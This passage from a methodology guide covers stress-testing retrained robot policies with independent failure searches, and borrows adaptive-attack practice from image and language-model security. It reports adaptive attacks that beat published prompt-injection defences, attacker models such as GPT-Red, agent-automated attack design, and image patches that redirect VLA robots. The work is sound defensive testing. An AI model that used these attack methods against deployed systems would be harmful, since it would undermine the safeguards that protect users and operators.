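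This also explains why repeating the first search tends to work badly after retraining. Suppose the engineers run A once, and the retraining fixes everything A found and breaks nothing else. Nine-tenths of the remaining failures are then socket failures, because A missed most of those. Another run of A would miss 82% of the remaining failures, while the search with the opposite weaknesses would miss 18%. Littlewood and colleagues prove that two runs of the same method always miss at least as many faults as the independence assumption predicts, and exactly as many only if every fault is equally hard to find.

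Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Of the 63 students in the final data, 27 checked the code without running it and 36 tested the running program. In the second program, checkers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and testers missed 49.3%, but the two groups tended to miss different faults. One fault was missed by 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. By the formula, a checker paired with a tester would miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with 25.3% for two checkers and 32.9% for two testers. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but a mixed pair still did best, missing 19.9% compared with 23.5% for two checkers and 28.2% for two testers.

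### Why different algorithms share blind spots

#### The score

Two algorithms that use the same score will both pass over failures that the score doesn't reward. An older driving study gives some idea of the size of this effect. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, altered the paths of other vehicles in recorded traffic to make self-driving systems fail. One of the systems, P3, collided in 8.5% of the unaltered scenes. The team tried five search algorithms against it:

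| Algorithm | Trials | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| NES (estimates which direction worsens the outcome) | 400 | 19.1% |
| "Random search" | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD (also estimates a direction) | 100 | 14.6% |

This comparison is rough because the methods had unequal numbers of trials, although Bayesian optimisation won despite having the fewest. The "random search" builds up its changes step by step, so it isn't random sampling in the sense used here.

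Changing the score made a bigger difference than changing the algorithm. When the score rewarded collisions and departures from the path a human driver had taken, P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenes. When it rewarded only discomfort and broken traffic rules, P3 collided in 9.0%, hardly more than in the unaltered scenes, but its sideways acceleration was the harshest of any version. Scoring by the closest distance between vehicles, an obvious choice, produced collisions in only 13.5%. Two good algorithms run with the discomfort score would probably both have missed most of the collisions.

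#### The parameterisation

A search's parameterisation, the set of variables it uses to describe a scenario, limits which scenarios the search can produce. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an annual competition in which entrants search simulated control systems, such as a car's automatic transmission, for inputs that violate a stated requirement. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per run.

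One requirement is that the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the entrants could choose their own format for the pedal signals, random sampling found a violation in one run out of ten, and three more sophisticated algorithms (ARIsTEO, ConBO-LS and Part-X) found none. With a fixed format, in which each pedal holds a position and then jumps to another, all four found a violation in every run. The formats chosen for ConBO-LS and Part-X had used smooth curves between pedal positions, which probably ruled out the sudden changes that cause the violation. A tester who ran all three sophisticated algorithms with their chosen formats could easily have concluded that the transmission was sound.

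Goel and colleagues' shape search has a similar dependence on the points that it is allowed to move. They compared points picked by a vision-language model with points picked by hand, and measured how far the search reduced each policy's success rate relative to its starting value. (A fall from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% drop.)

| Task | Drop with model-picked points | Drop with hand-picked points |
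|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | 76.3% | 63.4% |
| Opening drawers | 61.9% | 98.9% |
| Inserting plugs, position-based policy | 67.4% | 74.0% |
| Inserting plugs, point-cloud policy | 77.7% | 71.7% |

Whether hand-picked points or the model's points work better depends on the task. For plugs, Goel and colleagues suggest that the hand-picked points changed the surfaces that touch the socket, which matter most to a policy that works from positions. They suggest that the model's points changed visually prominent features, which matter more to a policy that uses depth cameras. If so, the two versions probably find different failures and would be worth running together, but the figures measure only how much damage each version did.

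In a comparison on 22 household objects, the team replaced the optimiser with random changes to the shape. With model-picked points, random changes reduced grasping success by 65.1% and optimisation reduced it by 76.3%. With points drawn at random from a list of candidates, the drops were 63.3% and 68.4%. Using the model's points, optimisation took 7.3 rounds on average to halve the success rate, while random changes took ten. Optimisation is clearly the better search here, but the choice of points matters about as much for grasping. Optimisation's advantage was 11 percentage points, and the gap between model-picked and hand-picked points was 13. For drawers, the choice of points made a difference of 37 percentage points.

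#### Starting points and filters

Many searches save effort by starting in places that look promising. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a hazardous object such as a knife into a scene and searches for a position that makes the robot do something unsafe. The object starts near the arm's usual path, in a placement checked to be able to cause the unsafe behaviour in a substitute VLA. The search then moves the object across the table towards the gripper's path for up to ten rounds. This triggers the unsafe behaviour in between 64.9% and 95.5% of attempts, depending on the VLA. But if a second algorithm used the same starting placements, it would also leave out those that the substitute VLA had handled safely.

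Filters can also make a search miss failures. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, a language model selects which vehicles the search may control. It rejects parked cars that aren't blocking the way, so later steps can't find a collision that begins when one of those cars pulls out.

#### The simulator

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) change the instruction and leave the scene as it is. They use reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent to make small edits, such as changing "mug" to "rnug". These edits reduced task success by an average of 20.6% across six VLAs.

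RedVLA and SABER are very different algorithms, but they miss some of the same failures. Both were developed on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, so neither can find a failure that depends on physics or camera effects that LIBERO leaves out. Each also changes only one input, so running both would still miss a failure that needs both an unusual instruction and an object in the way.

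#### The language model that proposes scenarios

Two searches that take their ideas from the same language model, as Srikanth and colleagues' instruction generators did, are likely to share its gaps in knowledge. GPT-4o, which picked points for Goel and colleagues, did badly on parts such as USB connectors, probably because its training data included few of them. The team let users pick the points by hand instead.

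The competition included one tool of this type, GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 to propose inputs. One requirement is that the car stays below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. GLLMPro found a violation on the first simulation in all ten runs, while random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations. The prompts kept the signals' original names, "throttle" and "brake", so full throttle was an obvious guess. But on a requirement about the gaps in a line of five cars, GLLMPro found a violation in only seven of ten runs, while random sampling found one in all ten, after an average of 37 simulations.

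### Pairs of searches on the same problems

Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definitive advantage. They don't compare pairs of tools, so the table applies the joint-miss formula to their success counts for the 16 requirements on the transmission and the line of cars, all with the fixed input format. At least one tool found a violation of each requirement, so every miss is a failure to find a violation that exists. Random sampling alone missed 15.0%.

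| Search added to random sampling | Misses on its own | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second run of random sampling | 15.0% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| ATheNA | 16.9% | 13.6% | 2.5% |
| ARIsTEO | 22.5% | 13.0% | 3.4% |
| ForeSee | 10.6% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| CRLFal | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Adding ATheNA or ARIsTEO to random sampling helped about as much as running random sampling again, although both are much more elaborate. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the system and checks the results on the real one. ATheNA combines an automatic score with one its team wrote by hand for each requirement. Both nearly always failed on the same two requirements as random sampling, the speed limit and one about the line of cars.

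ForeSee and CRLFal usually solved both. ForeSee splits a requirement into parts so that a quantity with large values, such as engine speed, doesn't mask one with small values. CRLFal is a reinforcement-learning adversary that receives feedback during each simulation about what is bringing the violation closer. More detailed feedback may explain their success, although ATheNA's extra score didn't have the same effect.

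Random sampling also found violations that ForeSee missed. For one requirement, random sampling found a violation in every run, after about 12 simulations on average, while ForeSee found none in ten runs. Replacing one of two ForeSee runs with a run of random sampling would reduce the share of requirements missed from 7.3% to 2.5%, even though random sampling is the weaker search overall.

These percentages are rough because they come from ten runs per requirement, and two requirements account for nearly all the joint misses. Some teams also tuned their tools for each problem. CRLFal's result is impressive because it used at most 100 simulations per run. The tested systems are much simpler than a VLA, so the tools' ranking may not carry over to robot policies.

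### Choosing the second and third search

The tester can first list the first search's score, parameterisation, starting points, simulator and source of proposals. The second search should differ in as many of these as the budget allows. If only one thing can change, changing the score or the parameterisation is usually better than changing the algorithm. The pairings below follow from how the methods work, not from measurements of overlap on robot policies.

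| First search | Second search to pair with it | What both may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES or another evolutionary search over scene settings | Quality-diversity search with a different score | Failures that depend on something neither search varies |
| Bayesian optimisation over a few settings | Evolutionary search over many more settings | Failures in very small regions |
| Reinforcement-learning adversary built from the original policy's failures | Evolutionary or Bayesian search started afresh on the retrained policy | Failures outside the ranges they share |
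| Language model that proposes scenes or wording | Numerical search over scenes, or instructions written by people | Combinations of scene and wording |
| Search that moves objects, such as RedVLA | Search that edits instructions, such as SABER | Combinations of the two, and anything the simulator leaves out |

The third search should be random sampling, unless it is already one of the first two. It doesn't use a score, so a flat or misleading score can't affect it. It needs no tuning and works the same way before and after retraining. It also helps check the other searches, because one that finds fewer failures than random sampling in the same number of rollouts may be faulty or badly suited to the policy.

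Random sampling has another advantage if the tester draws each scenario as often as the robot would meet it in use. Littlewood and colleagues note that the chance of finding a fault is then proportional to how much it contributes to failures in use. They also report the usual objection that such testing is inefficient because it ignores what engineers know about where faults are likely.

Random sampling often misses rare failures. Suppose the policy always fails in one-thousandth of the range. The chance that 1,000 random scenarios all miss that region is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 3,000 scenarios, it falls to 5%. If the region were a hundred times smaller, 3,000 scenarios would miss it 97% of the time. The other two searches are meant to find regions this small.

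### Dividing the budget

If there is no reason to prefer one search to another, the budget should be split evenly. Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two runs of method A would be as effective as two runs of method B, one run of each is better than two runs of either. With more methods and similar assumptions, the best plan is to divide the runs among them as equally as possible, so five runs of three methods should be split two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

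For this to work, the runs have to be comparable. The simplest way is to allow each run the same fixed number of rollouts or hours of computing, and this should include preparation. SABER's agent needs many rollouts for training before the search, and RedVLA needs ordinary rollouts to find the arm's usual path. Published comparisons often count differently. In the competition, ConBO-LS used 1,500 simulations in total for all of a system's requirements, while most other tools could use that many for each requirement.

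An even split isn't always best when one search is clearly stronger. Littlewood and colleagues sorted the railway faults into two classes and estimated how often checkers and testers missed each class. For a hypothetical program with equal numbers of each, they predict that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, even though the covariance is negative. Negative covariance only ensures that a mixed pair beats two runs of the weaker method. The difference here is tiny, and calculating by class makes repeating a method look better than it is, so the mixed pair could still be the better choice.

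Running two complete searches is also usually better than splitting the same budget among four unfinished ones, because most searches need several rounds to learn anything. With a third of the 12,800 rollouts that Goel and colleagues used on the plug, their search would stop after three of its ten rounds.

Suppose the plug company can run 30,000 rollouts and wants to include a full shape search. That leaves 17,200 rollouts, which it could split evenly between random sampling and a quality-diversity search over socket position, starting position and lighting. At ten rollouts per scenario, each would cover 860 scenarios. The company should fix the split before it sees any results, so that nobody is tempted to cut short a search that is finding too many failures.

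### Measuring the overlap

The tester can measure the overlap between searches on the original policy, because its failures are already partly known. Two searches rarely return the same scenario, so comparing groups of failures with the same cause makes more sense. The tester runs each search several times, pools the groups that any run found, and records how often each search missed each group.

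In this invented example, the company runs three searches five times each and finds four groups of failures:

| Cause of failure | Runs of A that miss it | Runs of B that miss it | Runs of C that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rim catches on the socket | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Arm starts too far to the left | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Socket is at the edge of its range | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
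| Plug slips in the gripper | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

B misses 25% of the groups on average and C misses 40%, so B is the better search on its own. To find the better partner for A, the company multiplies the miss rates in each row and averages the results. A and B together miss 17% of the groups, but A and C miss only 7%, so C is the better partner.

This calculation counts every group equally. The company could instead weight each group by how often it would cause a failure in use, or by how much harm it would do. Littlewood and colleagues show that the formula works the same way when each fault's weight is its contribution to the program's failures.

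Grouping also loses some information, because the failures in a group aren't all equally hard to find. In the railway data from both programs, the estimated joint misses of a checker and a tester were 18.8% by class and 18.9% by individual fault. For two checkers, the estimates were 20.7% by class and 24.4% by individual fault. Grouped results may be good enough for comparing pairs of different searches, but they can make repeating the same search look more effective than it is.

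If five runs of every search are impractical, the tester can run each search once and use the overlap to estimate how many failure groups remain unfound. Suppose search A finds 14 groups and search B finds 11, including 8 that A also found. Together they have found 17. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 14 × 11 ÷ 8, or about 19, so about two groups remain unfound. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the searches tend to miss the same failures, the true total is likely to be higher.

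None of these methods can count a failure that every search missed. In the competition, for example, no tool found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser. Either the condenser always meets the requirement, or every tool missed the violations. Planting known faults in a policy helps because the tester then knows of some failures without relying on a search to find them.

Retraining also changes the mix of failures, so overlap measured on the original policy is only a guide to overlap on the retrained one. If retraining mainly fixed the rim and starting-position failures, the last two rows of the table matter most. Counting only those rows, A misses 90% of the groups, B misses 40% and C misses 10%. The company should then give most of its remaining budget to C and some to random sampling, in case retraining has created failures that aren't in the table.

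## Adapting the search to the retrained policy

Retraining changes where a policy fails, so even a well-chosen second algorithm can search in the wrong places. The tester can aim it better by using the engineers' records of which failures they trained on, what they varied and what they left unchanged. An adaptive search is a new search against the retrained policy that uses this knowledge. It is still held out if the engineers learn nothing about it until they have finished the policy, even if the tester knows everything about the retraining.

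The practice comes from research on attacks against image classifiers, where most published defences failed once somebody designed an attack specifically for them.

### How adaptive attacks became the standard

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences against adversarial images, all from papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been reported to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them mainly hid the signal that standard attacks follow, so those attacks failed even though the model was still vulnerable. New attacks designed for these seven broke six completely and one partly. The attack on one defence, PixelDefend, reduced its accuracy from the reported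 46% to 9%.

The remaining two defences trained the model on adversarial examples. One generated fresh examples against the model throughout training, and the model still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly. The other used examples found earlier against a different model, plus fresh ones from a weaker attack. The model trained this way classified 15% correctly, even though the attack could change each pixel by only half as much. The two defences also differed in other ways, but the second is closer to retraining a robot policy on a fixed list of found failures.

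Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. The threat model sets out what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they may know about the model. If developers modify the defence after testing it, as they do when they retrain a robot policy, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

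Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They also warn against testing only with the attacks used in training, because the model may have learned to resist those attacks in particular. Even the strongest known attack may no longer be the strongest against a model trained on it.

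Most robots don't have an attacker, but Carlini and colleagues give a reason to run such tests anyway. Random tests easily miss very rare failures, so a determined search that finds no failures is much better evidence that unforeseen conditions won't cause one.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defences they examined. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original tests. The original testers had lacked a good account of why their own defence might fail.

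Several of the thirteen defences also included training on adversarial examples, and they were often less robust than that training alone. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a model won't resist strong attacks if the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples. The same could happen to a robot policy if engineers retrain it on the failures found by a weak search.

### Attempts to automate adaptation

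Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Also in 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four different attacks and needs no tuning by the user. They applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, including 13 models for which it was more than 10% lower.

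Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and researchers still use it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs it on 1,024 images per model. But AutoAttack uses the same four attacks against every defence, so it isn't adaptive in the sense of using knowledge about the defence.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, split existing adaptive attacks into reusable parts and wrote an algorithm that looks for the best combination against each new defence. On 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten models, and similar or slightly higher numbers for the rest. Yao and colleagues say this automates only some of the work, since people still have to invent new kinds of attack. Their tool can examine how a model runs but not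 how its developers trained it, which a robot tester most needs to know after retraining.

Language-model agents have since taken over more of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. *Claudini* (2026) reported that agent-designed attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods. These agents mostly recombined known ideas, as Yao's algorithm does, but they also wrote and tested the attacks themselves. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to survive at least this level of automated attack.

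These studies used different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly, but they are good evidence that adaptation doesn't always need an expert. A robot tester could reasonably have an agent read the retraining records and propose searches, then check whether the agent has overlooked an obvious weakness.

### The same problem in language models

Many developers of defences for language models went back to testing with fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences with adaptive attacks. For most of the 12, the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

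The most relevant case for retraining is MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist known prompt injections. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, while an adaptive search in the same setting succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. In their view, only training that generates new attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it generates. Robot scenarios allow much less freedom than written text, so the difference between old and new failures may be smaller, but a low failure rate on a static test set can't show whether it is.

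OpenAI's experiments with its attacker model GPT-Red show why old attacks become less useful. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed models, then took the attacks that had worked on each model and replayed them against the other eight. Many worked poorly on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each model. In another test, saved attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. If the team had replayed only old attacks, each new model could have looked safer even if it had new weaknesses.

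The live exercise avoids this problem because GPT-Red, which had also helped to train GPT-5.6, could adapt to the finished model. Its success rate still stayed below 4%, even though the test left out the additional safeguards used in real products. The adaptive attacks on most of the 12 defences had much higher success rates.

Responding to feedback also makes a search more efficient. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made separate attempts with one that revised its attack after each response. Given the same number of attempts, the attacker that revised succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

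### Adapting a robot search

A failure can also be specific to one robot policy. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered camera images so that a robot carried out a different task from the one in its instruction. Their best method for printed patterns succeeded in 72.8% of simulated rollouts on one VLA, InstructVLA. The same patterns succeeded in only 12.0% on a variant of InstructVLA with different inputs and no written reasoning step. Ye and colleagues report no new search against the variant, so its own weaknesses remain unknown.

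The steps below adapt the standard from image and language models to a robot policy.

#### Write the threat model

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a robot, the goals are the failures that count, such as dropping the plug or pressing too hard on the socket. The capabilities are the variables the search may change and their ranges. The knowledge is what the tester may see of the policy and its retraining.

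The threat model should be paired with a claim that a test could disprove. The plug company might claim that its policy succeeds in at least nine out of ten attempts for every combination of plug shape, socket position, starting position and lighting within stated ranges. One combination in which the policy reliably does worse would refute that claim. A failure with a plug outside the stated sizes would be useful to know about, but it wouldn't refute it.

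The tester should write the threat model before searching. Otherwise the company may be tempted to rule an embarrassing failure out of range afterwards.

#### Read the retraining recipe

The retraining recipe includes the scenarios in the retraining data, any variants generated from them, the reward or demonstrations used, and the share of original data. The tester uses it to guess what the retraining didn't cover. Tramèr and colleagues similarly read each defence's paper and code and wrote down reasons it might fail before they designed an attack.

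For the plug company, the list might look like this invented one:

| What the recipe shows | Guess about the new policy | Search to run |
|---|---|---|
| Plugs with wide rims always came with the socket near the centre | Wide rims still catch when the socket is near the edge | Change rim width and socket position together |
| Engineers reduced rim failures by rewarding a slower approach | The arm runs out of time when it starts far away | Start the arm at the limits of its range |
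| The new data used only three light settings | The policy handles those three settings but not others | Try settings between them and near the limits |
| The data contains few ordinary plugs | The policy has become worse at ordinary plugs | Search ordinary plugs in unusual positions |

Combinations of variables deserve particular attention because a recipe may cover the full range of rim widths and socket positions but include very few pairs of extreme values. Four variables with five settings each have only 20 individual settings but 625 combinations.

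The tester can't learn everything from the recipe, so it helps to watch some rollouts as well. After retraining, Zhao and colleagues' physical robot often moved its gripper to the same spot beside the bowl. An adaptive search could start by moving the bowl so that this habit causes a failure.

#### Change the score to match

Once the policy rarely fails, a success-or-failure score gives little guidance, so the tester needs a score that measures how close the policy comes to the suspected failure. This could be the smallest gap between rim and socket during insertion if the rim may catch, or the time left at the end if the arm may run out of time.

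The score only guides the search, and the task's outcome decides whether a scenario counts as a failure. A scenario with a very small gap at the rim is not a failure if the plug still goes in. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the thirteen original tests had used a score that didn't track success well, so even a perfect optimiser might not have found a working attack.

The score should also come from complete rollouts of the retrained policy. Ye and colleagues compared image changes optimised on recorded robot motions with ones optimised on the situations that the robot actually reached. Averaged over five VLAs, the changes optimised on recordings succeeded in 46.9% of rollouts, while those optimised on reached situations succeeded in 85.2%. On layouts not used to construct the changes, the figures were 43.2% and 75.9%. The recordings became misleading because each early action changes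 what the robot sees and does later.

#### Start both near and far from the repaired failures

Starting near a repaired failure tests whether the repair is too narrow. If the policy now handles a rim 2 millimetres wider than normal, the search can try 2.5 millimetres, or the same rim with the socket turned slightly. A search that starts far from repaired failures can find failures that the retraining caused or that the first search never reached. It also protects against wrong guesses about the recipe.

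Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points have worked well for image attacks. Robotics has no established number. The plug company could begin with ten, five near repaired failures with different causes and five spread randomly over the full range. It should record which start led to each failure. If all the failures come from the nearby starts, the engineers probably repaired individual cases rather than their causes. If they come from the random starts, retraining may have created new problems.

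#### Search again from scratch

The tester should discard any scores, statistical models and learned adversaries that came from the original policy. Old scenarios can serve as starting points once the tester has rescored them by running the new policy. Bayesian optimisation using the old scores, for example, would keep avoiding areas where the original policy did well, even if the new one fails there.

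Records of the robot's behaviour from before retraining are likely to make the search less effective afterwards. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from an experiment by Ye and colleagues. An attack guided by the robot's latest behaviour succeeded in 58.4% of rollouts, while one guided by a mixture of behaviour from all earlier rounds succeeded in 36.4%. In both cases the policy stayed the same and only the altered images changed from round to round, whereas retraining changes the policy itself.

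Starting afresh can be faster. Ye and colleagues' full method took about 89 minutes per task, including around 50 rollouts, compared with 396 minutes for the attack based on fixed recordings. But their method had access to the VLA's internal calculations, and a search without that access would need many more rollouts.

#### Continue until the yield levels off

A fixed search budget may end a search just as it begins to find failures. For image attacks, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed. For a robot, the tester can make the same check by counting groups of failures with the same cause.

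Suppose a 4,000-rollout search on the plug policy finds four groups. A second search, with 8,000 rollouts, finds those four and one more, so the yield is still rising. A third search, with 16,000 rollouts, finds nothing new, and the company stops after 28,000 rollouts in total. If the budget had run out after the second search, the company would have had to report that the yield was still rising.

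Planning a longer search from the start is better than extending one that has stalled. Many algorithms explore widely at first and then concentrate on the best area they have found, so extra steps at the end search that same area more closely. Croce and Hein designed one of their attacks to explore for longer when it has a larger budget. With the larger budget, it progressed more slowly at first but reached better results in the end.

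A yield that levels off applies only to that search, not to one with a different score or different variables.

### Combining the results scenario by scenario

When several searches test the same policy, Athalye and colleagues recommend combining the results for each case instead of averaging the searches' success rates. A case counts as safe only if every attack failed on it.

Suppose the plug company gives two searches the same ten starting scenarios. Each search may change a scenario within set limits, and it "breaks" the scenario if it finds a version in which the policy fails. Search A breaks two scenarios and search B breaks two others.

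| Starting scenarios | Search A | Search B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Broken | Unbroken | Broken |
| 3 and 4 | Unbroken | Broken | Broken |
| 5 to 10 | Unbroken | Unbroken | Unbroken |
| Share left unbroken | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The two searches average 80%, but the policy has a known weakness near four of the ten scenarios, so the correct figure is 60%. Reporting only the most successful search would also give 80%. To get the correct figure, the tester sets *s* to 1 when a search leaves a scenario unbroken and 0 when it breaks it, takes the lowest *s* for each scenario across all searches, and averages those values over the scenarios.

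Averaging also makes it possible to improve the result by adding poor searches. If the company adds a third search that is too weak to break anything, the average rises to about 87%, although the policy is no better. The combined figure stays at 60%, because an additional search can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result. The gap matters most when the searches find different failures.

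The tester can also save rollouts by running the searches in sequence. Yao and colleagues apply each further attack only to the images that earlier attacks failed to break. In the plug example, search B would then need to test only eight scenarios, and the combined figure would still be 60%. But the company would no longer learn how much the two searches overlap, because B would never try the scenarios that A had broken.

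For 60% of the starting scenarios, neither search found a failure nearby. This figure depends on how far each search could move from the start, and it does not measure how often the policy succeeds in normal use. The company can compare it with a later result only if the starting scenarios, limits and search budget are the same.

### How much access the searcher needs

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: its final outputs, its outputs with their probabilities, and everything inside it. For a retrained robot policy, access to the retraining recipe is a useful additional level. Each row below includes the access in the rows above it.

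| Access | What the searcher gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Success or failure in each rollout | Random sampling and searches based on success rates |
| Detailed records | Movements, forces, camera images and action probabilities | More informative scores and better guesses about causes |
| Retraining recipe | Training scenarios, rewards and generated variants | Searches aimed at gaps in the retraining |
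| Full access | Code, parameters and internal activity | Searches guided by how the policy chooses its actions |

Knowing more about a defence usually makes an attack stronger, but how much stronger varies. One of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, depended partly on a detail that the attacker wasn't supposed to know. Their search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Secrecy had therefore made MELON look better than it was.

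The best evidence in robotics comes from *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, in which the policies are ordinary computer code that the adversary reads. If the code locates an object only once, at the start, the adversary can move the object during the rollout. If the robot always retries a failed grasp from the same direction, the adversary can block that direction with an obstacle.

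The study compared three ways of choosing the scenes that another agent used to revise the policy. On 12 tasks, revising on randomly chosen scenes lowered the policy's success rate under unfamiliar conditions by 0.3 percentage points. Revising on scenes chosen by an adversary that saw only records of the policy's attempts raised it by 2.5 points, and the gain was 14.8 points when the adversary also read the code. Reading the code helped the adversary choose useful training scenes, but the comparison doesn't measure how many failures each adversary found.

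Anyone who uses this adversary for a final safety test should also change two of its training rules. It gets no reward for a failure that later revision doesn't fix, and it can no longer propose a type of change after two attempts bring almost no reward. These rules save effort during training, but in a test they could steer the adversary away from the failures that are hardest to fix.

A tester can't read a neural-network policy the way they would read code, and the nearest substitute is knowing how it was trained. Athalye and colleagues say that a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and run the model on chosen inputs. That is a sensible minimum for robots too, but the tester also needs to know the retraining scenarios so they can look for gaps between them.

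Testers looking for ordinary failures can use the policy's internals, even if nobody in a factory will have access to them. A badly placed lamp causes the same failure whether a tester found it by reading the training recipe or by luck, and the tester's knowledge only shortens the search. Limiting access makes sense if the test simulates an attacker with limited knowledge. Commercial secrecy can also justify limiting access, and in that case the report should list what the tester couldn't see.

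### Where robots differ from image classifiers

Image researchers usually limit an attack to very small changes, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. This limit is convenient because changes that small almost never alter what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the limit doesn't match real threats well, but it lets different teams test the same claim.

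Robot scenarios have no equivalent limit. Moving a lamp across the room is a large but ordinary change. A three-millimetre shift may matter a great deal for a socket but not at all for a bowl. The tester therefore has to base the ranges on the place where the robot will work, so two companies with similar robots may reasonably choose different ranges.

Robot tests also take longer than image tests. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps to attack an image, and Carlini and colleagues say that attacks without access to a model's internals can take more than 100,000 queries. If each rollout takes one minute, 30,000 rollouts on a physical arm would take three weeks of continuous running, so most of the search has to happen in simulation, with hardware reserved for confirming the most important failures.

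Testing part of a policy may take fewer resources than testing the whole. The adversary in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* can build a scene and run only the code that locates objects, without moving the robot. A tester could do the same with a neural policy that has a separate vision component, then run full rollouts only in scenes where that component makes an error.

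Security researchers object to limits on an attacker's computing time because a real attacker could use more. If a robot faces no attacker, its tester can accept such a limit. But the limit applies only to the search, and the robot may meet far more situations in years of use than the tester could ever try.

Robots are also less repeatable than most image classifiers. Suppose the plug policy succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario, and a search marks a scenario as broken when it finds a version with five or fewer successes in ten rollouts. Each version has a 0.16% chance of doing that badly. If the search tries 300 versions of each starting scenario, it has about a 39% chance of marking the scenario as broken by luck. The tester should therefore rerun every apparent failure with fresh rollouts before counting it, and this becomes more important as the number of searches grows.

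Finally, keeping altered scenarios possible is harder for robots than for image classifiers. Slight noise doesn't stop a picture from showing a cat, but a slightly larger rim may stop a plug from fitting its socket. Wallace and colleagues had a similar problem in the searches for GPT-Red, and used software and language models to reject invalid attacks, which earned no reward. When GPT-Red replaced an image in a document, the new image had to preserve the facts needed for the original task.

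Testers can run simple checks before each rollout, such as whether objects overlap, the arm can reach the target and the plug's specified dimensions fit the socket. For some failures, they will still need to demonstrate that the task is possible. This becomes more important as the policy improves, because if retraining removes most genuine failures, impossible scenarios will make up a larger share of what the search still finds.

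## Checking whether a clean result can be trusted

When a held-out search finds no failures, the policy may be sound within the tested ranges, or the search may have been too weak to find those that remain. Weak searches are common. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for weak searches and applied it to the published evaluations of 13 defences for image classifiers. Eleven of the evaluations failed the test, and stronger attacks broke all 13 defences.

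The tester can run the six checks below in order and repair the search whenever it fails one. The policy needs checking too, because it can pass a good search by losing an ability that the search never tested.

### How a search loses its direction

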